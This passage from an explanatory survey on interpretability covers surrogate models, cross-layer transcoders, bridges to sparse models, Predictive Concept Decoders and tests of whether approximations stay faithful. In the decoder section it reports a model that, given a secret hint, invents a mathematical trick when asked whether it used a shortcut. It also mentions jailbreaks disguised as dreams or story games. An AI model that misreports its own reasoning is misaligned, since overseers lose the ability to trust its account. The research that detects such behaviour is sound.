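### A simpler case of the same trade-off

The trade-off is easier to see when the companion is a single linear formula. *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos, 2025) trained small neural networks on tables of data, such as housing records, and trained a linear surrogate alongside each one. The surrogate multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone can see how much each input counts.

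The surrogate, g, learns to match the network, f. The network has two goals, to predict the correct answer and to stay close to the surrogate. The second goal uses the squared difference between their outputs:

D = (f(x) − g(x))²

Charalampakos and colleagues choose a new balance between the two goals at every step instead of fixing a weight λ in advance. They use the shortest weighted average of the two gradients because, unless it is zero, a small enough step against it reduces both losses.

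Suppose the network has two weights, the prediction gradient is (2, 0) and the surrogate gradient is (0, 1). The shortest weighted average of the two gradients uses 20% of the first and 80% of the second, which gives (0.4, 0.8). A small step in the opposite direction reduces both losses at the same rate, since 2 × 0.4 and 1 × 0.8 are both 0.8.

The rule stops when no small step would improve both goals, which can happen long before prediction is as good as it could be. For example, if the surrogate matches the network perfectly, the surrogate gradient is zero. The shortest combination then gives no weight to the prediction gradient, and the network stops learning.

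The table shows results on new data. For comparison, the researchers trained networks without the second goal and fitted the surrogates afterwards. F1 measures classification accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and measure | Linear model alone | Network trained separately | Network trained jointly | D, separate | D, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, squared error (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0009 |
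| Housing, squared error (lower is better) | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.014 |
| Adult, F1 (higher is better) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.00001 |
| Magic, F1 (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.00003 |

Joint training reduced the mismatch by more than 99% on Adult and Magic and by about 95% on the other two datasets. Charalampakos and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as less than 3% in absolute terms, but on Magic the F1 score fell by 4 percentage points, which is half of the network's advantage over a linear model. On Housing, the error rose by about 17%.

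When the researchers trained the network and surrogate at the same time but gave the network no gradient from D, the mismatch fell on only one of the four datasets, Magic, from 0.11 to 0.05. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the network, not from training the two together.

The changed networks were also easier for other surrogates to approximate. LIME, which fits a separate linear model around each example, matched the jointly trained networks better on every dataset. On Housing, the average mismatch fell from 5.67 to 0.085. Like the results with new SAEs in the forum experiment, this suggests that the networks hadn't adapted only to the surrogate used in training, but it doesn't show that they still did the same things as before.

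When a surrogate matches the network almost perfectly, there may be little reason to keep the network, because people could use the surrogate directly and have no separate model to explain. On Housing, the network's squared error was 0.27 and its average squared difference from the surrogate was 0.014, so the surrogate's squared error can't be more than about 0.41. If the network's errors were unrelated to its differences from the surrogate, the surrogate's squared error would be about 0.28, almost as low as the network's.

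This is hard to reconcile with the error of 0.43 for the linear model trained directly on the task, because a surrogate of the same form should not do much better. The linear model may have been poorly trained, or the two measures may use different scales. Charalampakos and colleagues suggest that future work should use more than measures of mismatch to test the quality of the explanations.

They also tried to limit how far the network could drift by training a copy of a trained network to match a surrogate while staying close to the original's predictions. On Housing, the mismatch fell from 0.31 to 0.08, with no reported increase in prediction error. This looks like a better trade-off than the main method if the goal is to explain the original network. But the copy's reported prediction scores are identical to the original's on every dataset, including the variation between runs, so they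 may be the original's scores.

### Sparse dictionaries in newer training methods

In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict concepts from a trained SAE as well as the next token. The model mixes the predicted concepts into its hidden state. They report that it learns from less data than a model trained only on next tokens and performs better on several benchmarks. An objective built from SAE features can therefore improve prediction, but it doesn't necessarily make the rest of the hidden state easier to read.

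*FactorEngram* (2026) trains a sparse dictionary as part of the model. The dictionary belongs to a memory that stores information about short sequences of tokens. A penalty added to the next-token loss encourages the memory to use only a few dictionary entries for each sequence. The model uses the dictionary to make its predictions, so there is no reconstruction to insert and no loss gap. But the penalty applies only to the memory, so the rest of the model can remain as hard to interpret as before. The entries also have no predefined meanings, unlike the named concepts that Ismail and colleagues trained jointly with their model.

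Other work focuses on the dictionary. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) first trains sparse features at a model's last layer against the model's output probabilities. It then works backwards, training the features at each layer to predict those at the next. As in end-to-end training, the aim is to find features that matter for the output, not just ones that reconstruct the activations.

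*SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary for several language models. To add another model, it keeps the dictionary fixed and trains a new encoder and decoder to translate between the dictionary and that model's activations. Chen and colleagues also kept their SAE fixed, but they changed the language model to fit it. With a shared dictionary, researchers can reuse feature descriptions without changing the models, but they still need to check that a feature described in one model means the same thing in another.

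## Replacement models and bridges: approximating a model without changing it

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations at one point. To follow how the model gets from one point to the next, researchers train companion models that imitate part of its computation. Only the companion's weights receive gradients, so the original model's next-token loss doesn't change, even if the companion is useless. Training the companion takes compute, and its errors become errors in the explanation.

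### Cross-layer transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda studied a companion model called a transcoder in 2024. A transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. This helps with tracing circuits. An SAE feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so one feature's effect on another depends on what else those neurons receive. A transcoder replaces the neurons, which simplifies the links between features.

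Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version that covers a whole model. Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has features at every layer, and each feature helps to predict the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one. At layer ℓ, the features read the residual stream, x_ℓ:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

JumpReLU keeps a number if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The CLT then predicts the layer's MLP output, y_ℓ, by adding up the contributions of all the features at this layer and earlier ones:

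ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,k→ℓ a_k, for k = 1 to ℓ

Suppose the output of layer 3 is a single number. A feature in layer 1 has an activation of 2 and adds 1.5 per unit of activation to the predicted output, and a feature in layer 3 has an activation of 1 and adds 0.4 per unit. The predicted output is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.4 = 3.4. If the real output is 3.6, the squared error is 0.04.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

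L_MSE = Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖², over all layers

L_sparsity = λ Σ tanh(c‖W_dec,i‖a_i), over all features

Here ‖W_dec,i‖ is the combined size of feature i's output weights, and c is a constant. Including the weights stops the CLT from lowering the penalty just by rescaling its activations. Tanh rises quickly and then levels off at 1. For example, tanh(0.5) is 0.46, tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(6) is almost exactly 1. Switching off a strong feature therefore lowers its tanh term by nearly 1, while halving its strength barely changes the term, so the penalty should cause little shrinkage.

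Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

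A model often repeats and strengthens the same information over many layers, and a CLT can represent this with one feature instead of one per layer. When the research model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the CLT combined into features in layer 1. This shortens the explanation, but the target model may actually use the longer chain. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* found in a toy model that sparsity penalties can lead a CLT to replace a multi-step circuit with several single-step ones.

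### Two kinds of replacement model

Researchers can build two kinds of replacement model from a trained CLT. The full replacement model substitutes the CLT's predictions for every MLP output and otherwise runs normally. The local replacement model is built for a single prompt. Barez and colleagues describe it as reusing the target's attention patterns and normalisation statistics from that prompt and adding a correction at each layer for the CLT's error.

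| | Full replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | The CLT's predictions | The CLT's predictions plus the error at each layer |
| Attention patterns | Calculated from the replacement's own activations | Copied from the target |
| Text it applies to | Any text | One prompt |
| Agreement with the target's top token | 50% in the main test | Always, on that prompt |

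The 50% figure is for the largest CLT on the research model. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on varied text, using only tokens that the target had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy ones. The two models would presumably agree more often on ordinary text. The test also counts near misses and complete failures the same way. If the correct token gets a probability of 0.35 and another gets 0.36, the replacement fails, just as it would if the correct token got 0.01, so the result can't be converted into a loss gap.

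Small errors can explain a match rate this low, because each layer of the replacement takes the imperfect output of earlier layers as input. These inputs also differ from the CLT's training data, which contained only the target's real activations. For example, if each of 17 layers had an independent 4% chance of changing the answer, the original answer would remain unchanged only about half the time.

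Agreement also depends heavily on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the model's top token 98.7% of the time. But that test used only 50 prompts for each stage of the memory process, so the result isn't comparable with the 50% agreement on varied text.

Corrections make the local replacement model match the target exactly. In the earlier example, the CLT predicted 3.4 and the real output was 3.6, so the local model adds 0.2. Goodfire's independent replication, *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, corrects the outputs in the same way. Like the residual in Steerling-8B, these corrections would make the match exact even if the CLT's features were random, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right.

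### Tracing a prediction

The local model is useful because copying the attention patterns and normalisation makes the direct links between features linear. The contribution of feature s to feature t is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight:

A_s→t = a_s w_s→t

If two earlier features contribute 1.2 and −0.2 and an error term contributes 0.3, the input to feature t is 1.3. Ameisen and colleagues draw all these contributions as an attribution graph, which runs from the prompt's tokens through the features to the predicted token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so they remove the least influential ones. With their usual settings, about a tenth of the nodes remain, and the graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

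For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph contains separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. One feature responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Other features promote answers of roughly the right size, and together the two paths favour 95.

Error terms have no inputs, so the graph can't explain the influence that starts at them. In a graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", 61% of the influence on the predicted word, "telephone", came from the prompt's tokens through the CLT's features, and the rest started at error terms. With per-layer transcoders, only 37% came from the prompt. These figures are for a single prompt. In a graph for a malware request written with scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so the researchers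 couldn't trace why the model refused.

Because the method copies the model's attention patterns, its graph also doesn't show why the model attended to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph links this prediction to the earlier "Sally". Models often find such a word by looking for what followed the last "Aunt", but the graph would not show this step, which takes place in the copied attention patterns.

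### What the perturbation tests found

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the target uses the mechanisms in a graph by changing features and observing the effect on the target itself. When they reversed the activation of the features for a final digit of 6 in the addition example, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if the two paths are separate. The last digit matched that of 9 plus 9, but suppressing the features for the final 9 produced 91 and not 92, so they warned against reading too much into the exact numbers.

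They also tested the graphs more systematically on 20 prompts. They switched off each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked the effects perfectly. This is encouraging, but some of the agreement was almost guaranteed because the tests, like the graphs, held attention fixed, so a feature's direct effect on another nearly had to match the graph. The tests are more informative about whether the graph predicts indirect effects, which pass through other features.

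A stricter test applied the same perturbation to the target model and the local replacement model, then compared the resulting changes in their activations. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Even the best possible rescaling would only reduce the error to about 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the mismatch at this layer seems to come from the direction of the change and not its size.

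The mismatch grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the changes. Larger CLTs reconstructed activations better but did slightly worse on this test. The researchers suspect the sizes are wrong because the local model keeps the original normalisation, while the target's normalisation would adjust to the change. Their case studies usually succeeded, but those tests were coarser because the researchers often changed several features at once, pushed them well past zero, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

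### What a better imitation costs

CLTs require a lot of computing resources because each feature needs a separate set of output weights for every layer it writes to. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. If each feature writes to its own layer and all later ones, a set of 16 features, one from each layer, needs 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 output vectors of 2,048 numbers. With 65,536 such sets, the CLT has about 18 billion output weights, compared with about 1 billion parameters in the model itself.

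Training took 17 hours on eight H100 chips, and the target's activations would have filled about 20 terabytes without compression. CLTs trained with this software explained about 70% to 80% of the variation in MLP outputs. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for a high replacement score, the share of influence that comes from the prompt rather than from error terms, but the results were unstable.

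Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would take about 210 hours on one H100 for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion, though the larger run would also use more features and more text. They found that CLTs did at least as well as per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, since a CLT needs fewer features.

Some of this effort may go into details that don't affect predictions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders with a much simpler approximation that keeps only the most active neurons in each MLP layer. Without any correction, this approximation did badly. With a single linear map trained to adjust each layer's output, its predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original model's than the transcoders' did, even though it reconstructed the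 activations much less accurately.

This result contrasts with Ameisen and colleagues' finding that neurons did worse on both measures. But the comparison may favour the neurons, because the training for their linear map included the KL divergence. Karvonen's experiments with SAEs suggest that a short stage of similar training could improve the transcoders too.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features closely match individual neurons, and that these features accounted for more than half of all feature activations in the later layers of the Gemma 3 models. The remaining features varied more between training runs and were worse at matching how the original layer responds to small changes. These results support Arora and colleagues' report that sparse circuits can be found in ordinary neurons. But transcoders captured some concepts that neurons did not. For specific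 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase in 76% of cases, while neurons almost never did.

### Bridges to a sparse model

A CLT approximates only the MLP layers. Gao and colleagues tried to approximate a whole model, including its attention layers. They took a trained dense model and trained a weight-sparse transformer alongside it, hoping that the sparse model's clearer circuits would explain the dense one.

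The two models represent information differently, so the researchers placed a "bridge" before every attention and MLP layer, which gives eight bridges in a model with four transformer blocks. Each bridge has an encoder, f, and a decoder, g. The encoder translates dense activations into sparse ones by applying a linear map and keeping only the largest values. The decoder translates them back with another linear map.

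The sparse model learns to predict text as usual, and an extra loss rewards accurate translation in both directions:

L_NMSE = Σ [NMSE(f_i(d_i), s_i) + NMSE(g_i(s_i), d_i)]

Here d_i and s_i are the dense and sparse activations at bridge i, and NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the activations. As with SAEs, a small error can still change the prediction, so Gao and colleagues also ran mixtures of the two models:

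- **From dense to sparse.** The dense model processes the text up to bridge i. The encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes the prediction.
- **From sparse to dense.** The sparse model goes first, the decoder translates its activations, and the dense model finishes.

In both cases, training minimises the KL divergence between the mixture's predictions and those of the dense model on its own. When the dense model finishes the prediction, the gradient passes back through its layers to the bridge and the sparse model, but training doesn't update the dense weights.

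These mixtures push each layer of the sparse model to perform the same computation as the corresponding dense layer, instead of only matching the dense model's final output. Ideally, the researchers would train on every possible mixture of dense and sparse layers, but eight attention and MLP layers give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, so they used only the about 16 that switch models once.

The dense model's predictions don't get worse, but weight-sparse training takes so much compute that Gao and colleagues don't expect to explain a frontier model fully this way. They suggest training a bridged sparse model only on text related to an important behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

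### Editing the dense model through a bridge

To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues looked for a channel in the sparse model that seemed to represent a concept. They measured how the channel's activation differed between two versions of a prompt, used the bridge to translate that difference, and added the result to the dense model's activations.

Suppose a channel is 1 for a double quotation mark and −1 for a single one, and the bridge maps each unit of the channel to (0.3, −0.1) in the dense model. Changing a double mark to a single one changes the channel by −2, so the edit adds (−0.6, 0.2) to the dense activations. At half strength, it adds (−0.3, 0.1).

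In the quotation experiment, both models had four layers, and the sparse model's circuit resembled the one for closing strings described earlier. The researchers gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then edited its activations as if the mark had been single. The model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply as they strengthened the edit.

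The second experiment used another sparse model attached to the same dense model. In Python, the line "while True" should end with a colon, while "return True" should end with a new line. One sparse channel was strongly negative throughout lines that began with "if", "while" or "except", which all end with a colon. The researchers gave the dense model code ending in "return True" and edited its activations as if the line had started with "while". The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than the probability of a single quotation mark had in the first experiment. They concluded that the edit had only partly changed the dense model's representation of how the line should end.

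Gao and colleagues describe this work as preliminary. They tested only two behaviours in a small model and chose the channels by hand. The edits show that the bridges can translate some concepts well enough to change the dense model's output. But because editing the dense model's activations skips the steps that produced them, this isn't evidence that it calculates those concepts in the same way as the sparse model.

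### Predictive Concept Decoders

A companion model can also learn to answer questions about a target model without replacing any of the target's layers. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained one at the research organisation Transluce to explain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

Their companion has two parts. An encoder reads the target's activations at one middle layer and keeps the 16 most active of 32,768 concepts for each token:

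a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

The decoder is a copy of the target with a small LoRA correction. It receives a′ and a question, such as "Is the assistant using any shortcuts to get the answer?", but not the original activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its choice of concepts can't depend on the question. People can inspect the few concepts behind an answer using descriptions that another model wrote, but the decoder is as hard to interpret as any other language model with 8 billion parameters.

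The companion first learns by predicting ordinary web text. Each passage has 48 tokens. The target reads the first 32, and the encoder reads the target's activations for the last 16 of those. The decoder then has to predict the remaining 16 tokens of the passage, s_1 to s_16:

L = −Σ log p(s_t | earlier tokens in s, a′)

The decoder doesn't receive the first 32 tokens, so its only information about them comes from the concepts. If the passage is about a football match, for example, a concept for sport would help it predict the next words.

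This objective needs no labels, but the encoder, like a probe, may pick up information that the target doesn't use. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match the target's predictions instead of the actual text, but the interpretability of the concepts then stopped improving earlier in training.

Many concepts also stopped activating. By 72 million tokens, nearly a third were never among the top 16, so the researchers added a loss that moves inactive concepts toward activations they almost match. This kept more than 90% in use.

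In a second stage, the encoder stayed fixed while the decoder learned to answer questions about what the target assumes about its users. On age and gender, two attributes left out of this training, the companion eventually did about as well as LatentQA, an earlier method that gives the decoder all the activations. The companion did poorly with a fixed SAE as its encoder instead.

### What the decoders could reveal

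Huang and colleagues also tested the companion on behaviours that the target doesn't report reliably. In one test, they used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions, and asked what the target was thinking about. When the request was disguised as a dream, the companion identified the harmful action 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for every other method. When the request was hidden in a storytelling game, removing the limit of 16 concepts during the test more than tripled the companion's success rate.

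In another test, the researchers asked the target for large prime numbers and gave it the answers as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, the target usually made up a clever mathematical trick. The companion could reveal that the target had used the hint, but it did best without the 16-concept limit. With the limit, it had some success only after the full 72 million tokens of training. The limit makes the companion's answers easier to check, but it can also remove information the companion needs.

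Huang and colleagues also added directions for 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, to the target's activations. The companion named the added concept much more often than LatentQA or the target itself did. However, an SAE's features were more directly relevant than the companion's concepts, and the researchers say SAEs may still be the best dictionaries for studying a model's activations. The interpretability of the companion's concepts had begun to level off by around 100 million tokens of training.

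Checking the companion's answers against its concepts can be difficult. When the target refused harmful requests, its refusals usually cited user safety, but the companion's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. Huang and colleagues treat it as corroborating evidence that a concept related to legal matters was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. But that concept's description also includes full stops and references to future events, so it could be active for other reasons. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that directly testing why the target refused would be hard.

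## Whether an approximation stays faithful

A companion model can do well on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another, so it helps to test separately whether it matches the target's outputs on familiar inputs, matches them on new kinds of input, uses the same internal steps, and keeps matching the target after developers train the target further.

Suppose a target model adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n by keeping a running total. For n = 4, the total goes 1, 3, 6, 10. Two companion models approximate it. One is a lookup table of the answers for n = 1 to 10 that returns 55 for any larger n. The other uses the formula n(n + 1)/2. Both match the target's answers for n from 1 to 10.

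| Test | Target | Lookup table | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar input: n = 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| New input: n = 12 | 78 | 55 | 78 |
| Internal steps: add 1 to the running total after the second step, n = 4 | 11 | No running total to change | No running total to change |
| Further training: the target learns to add only even numbers, n = 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

The formula and the original target both give the right answer for every n, so no choice of n can distinguish them. The difference still matters to someone who cares only about outputs, because developers edit and retrain models. A developer who trusted the formula to describe how the target works would look inside the target for a multiplication that it never performs.

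### Matching on new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) presented early evidence in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that an approximation that matches a model well may not match it on new inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to 10 deep. The models had to predict closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after the opening ones. The models seemed to do this by computing the nesting depth at each position, then attending to the most recent unmatched bracket at the right depth.

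The researchers simplified the attention layer that finds the matching bracket in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions.** They found the main directions in which the layer's keys and queries vary, using a method called singular value decomposition, and discarded the rest.
- **Clusters.** They sorted the keys and queries into groups and replaced each one with the centre of its group.
- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the attention to the best-matching key.

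On new strings with familiar bracket patterns, the simplified model needed only four dimensions to reproduce nearly 100% of the original model's predictions. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

The model simplified with one-hot attention matched the original closely, except on strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those strings, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better.

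Discarding dimensions can cause this kind of mismatch because the features that vary most are not always the ones that matter. Suppose each key contains two numbers. The first is 3 at odd depths and −3 at even ones, and the second is 0.3 or −0.3 and separates depth 3 from depth 5. The first number accounts for 99% of the variance, so keeping only that number seems almost perfect. It is enough to choose correctly between matches at depths 3 and 4, but not between matches at depths 3 and 5. Friedman and colleagues' analysis suggests that the simplified keys and queries similarly captured whether a depth was odd or even but lost finer distinctions.

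They found a smaller version of the problem in four-layer models that predicted the next character in Java functions. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original model got right. Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, which the models hadn't seen. The gap was largest for a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the function. When they kept 16 of its 64 dimensions, the model made the same prediction for 75% of characters in repeated words in Java, but for as few as 61% in the other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text, and there was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java.

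These models were small, and simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger errors. Friedman and colleagues thought that fitting the simplifications to more varied data could help in some cases but might still miss important features that vary little.

### A close match can miss the target's advantage

Even on familiar inputs, a high fidelity score can leave out what makes the target useful. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained linear surrogates to imitate small neural networks and measured fidelity with a linearity score:

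λ = 1 − (average squared difference between the network and the surrogate) / (variance of the network's outputs)

A score of 1 means the surrogate matches the network perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the network's average output. Eshbaugh used the same kind of score, R², to measure how well each model predicted the correct answers.

For a network that predicts medical insurance costs, the surrogate explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs (λ = 0.92). But its R² on the task itself was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the task. The surrogate therefore matched the network closely but kept none of the network's advantage over the linear model. This is possible because that advantage was only 9 percentage points of the variation in the data, and the surrogate left 8% of the variation in the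 network's outputs unexplained.

The surrogate did much worse than the linear model, which is harder to explain. If both are least-squares fits to the same data, the surrogate's extra error equals the part of the network's error that a linear formula could have corrected. That part would be 0.11 (0.78 − 0.67) of the network's total error of 0.13. A well-trained network shouldn't leave so much easily corrected error, so one of the models may fit poorly, or the test data may differ from the training data.

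In a second experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of incomes and also tested them on the top and bottom 10%. The fidelity score was 0.29 for low incomes and about 0.65 for both middle and high incomes. Despite the similar scores for middle and high incomes, the surrogate was less accurate than the network for middle incomes, with a typical error 0.199 higher, but more accurate for high incomes. Its typical error there was 0.086 lower than the network's, because the network itself did much worse on high incomes.

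Whether low accuracy is a fault depends on what the surrogate is meant to explain. A surrogate for explaining the network should reproduce its mistakes, so being more accurate than the network at high incomes is also a failure to match it. But if people want to understand house prices, the surrogate should predict them accurately, even where the network is wrong.

### Agreement on answers and on reasons

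Researchers without access to a company's model sometimes study an open one and hope their findings apply to the company's model too. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The surrogates were not trained to imitate the target, so they may agree with it less than a trained companion would, but the same tests apply to both kinds of model.

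Their main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured each prediction by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no". They then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and called the resulting change in log-odds that sentence's attribution. For example, if deleting a sentence lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 0.6, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.41, so the sentence's attribution is 0.98.

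For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the squared correlation between the two models' predictions and, separately, between their attributions. A value of 1 means the two models' numbers match exactly after rescaling. The table shows the medians over all pairs.

| Questions | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "yes" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
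| Correct answer is "no" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "yes" and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Correct answer is "no" and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

An earlier conference abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* concluded that agreement on predictions "substantially overstates" agreement on behaviour. The first row supports this, but the others show that much of the difference comes from mixing questions whose answer is "yes" with questions whose answer is "no". Two models that usually know the answer will both have high log-odds on the first kind and low log-odds on the second, so they will look similar even if their confidence varies in unrelated ways within each kind. The last two rows use only the questions that both models answered correctly. This limits how much the models' predictions can vary together, so Chlenski and colleagues treat the reversal as a diagnostic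 and not as a replacement for the main result.

Agreement on attributions is still only moderate in every row, and random variation doesn't seem to explain this, since repeated measurements agreed with one another at 0.91 or higher. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the median agreement between models on all questions fell from 0.45 to 0.17, while agreement on predictions stayed at 0.72.

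Comparing only the models' attention, or only the size of their activation changes, would also have made them seem much more alike than they were. The open models attended to very similar parts of the prompt, with a median agreement of 0.90, but one model's attention pattern explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. Deleting a sentence changed the models' final activations by similar amounts, but whether the change favored "yes" or "no" was less consistent across models.

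### The same internal steps

A good result on the usual fidelity scores doesn't show that a companion has learned how its target works. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values matched fully trained ones on one such score, next-token loss.

The problem is more serious for transcoders, which imitate a computation instead of describing activations. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, created a simple case where a transcoder produces the right outputs by a different method. The target receives a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

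|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each number in the training data is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data with a sparsity penalty learns the target's neurons almost exactly.

Olah then added one repeated input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which made up 5% of the data in the main example. The target handles p like any other input, but the transcoder learned a feature that detects p and produces the whole output for it. The features for the first three numbers also stopped activating on p.

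Memorising the answer for p lowers the sparsity penalty, because it needs only one active feature, while the target's method needs three. The memorised feature formed only with both repetition and a sparsity penalty.

The shortcut gives the right answer for p but can fail on similar inputs. Suppose the memorised feature adds p × ReLU(p·x − 2) to the output, and no other feature is active near p. When the input is p, p·x is 3, so the first three outputs are 1, 1 and 1. If the first input falls to 0.9, the target returns 0.9, 1 and 1, but the transcoder returns 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, because one feature controls all three outputs.

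A test that measures how the outputs respond to small changes can detect this. The Jacobian, J, is a table of how much each output changes per unit of change in each input. For the first three numbers at p, the two Jacobians in this illustration are:

| | Target | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second output | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third output | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

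Olah added a penalty on the difference between them:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The difference is 6 in the illustration, because six entries are 1 instead of 0. Calculating the full Jacobian would take too much computation for a large model, so the method estimates the difference by testing changes in random directions. The penalty removed the memorised feature, but the features for the three numbers remained slightly distorted.

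Olah describes the work as very preliminary. A transcoder might learn to manipulate its Jacobian, and an exact match may not be desirable in a real model because superposition adds small accidental effects. Memorisation isn't always wrong, because language models probably memorise some repeated text, and a faithful transcoder should then have a memorised feature too.

An ordinary transcoder has to match each layer's real output in a single step, which limits how far it can depart from the model it approximates. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained, which allowed those in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* to skip intermediate steps.

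Researchers often check an explanation by switching off the parts of the model it identifies and seeing whether performance falls. Li and Subramani (2026) show in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that this isn't enough. They looked for circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP layers, switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit, depending on the method used to find the circuits. Most of these circuits shared the same MLP layers, which seem to matter for many tasks.

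The two methods also differed in which components they identified as important. Their circuits for the same task shared 23% of their components, while one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but less consistent across examples. Only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit also appeared in the circuits for at least half of that task's examples. A better test is to predict a specific effect and compare it with the effect of changing unrelated parts.

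### After the target changes

Ordinary chat training seems to leave many SAEs usable. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, a 2024 forum post, reported that SAEs trained on two base models worked about as well on the chat versions as SAEs trained on the chat versions themselves. But the base-model SAEs failed on a small share of activations that were unusually large, and SAEs trained on a third base model, the first version of Gemma 2B, didn't transfer to its chat version.

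In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), an SAE trained on the base Gemma 2 2B model raised next-token loss by 0.863 nats in that model and by 0.886 nats in the chat version. The extra 0.023 nats is small, but the SAE was already a poor replacement in the base model, where the higher loss cut the typical probability of the correct token by 58%. The test also used web text, while chat training probably changes a model's behaviour more in conversations.

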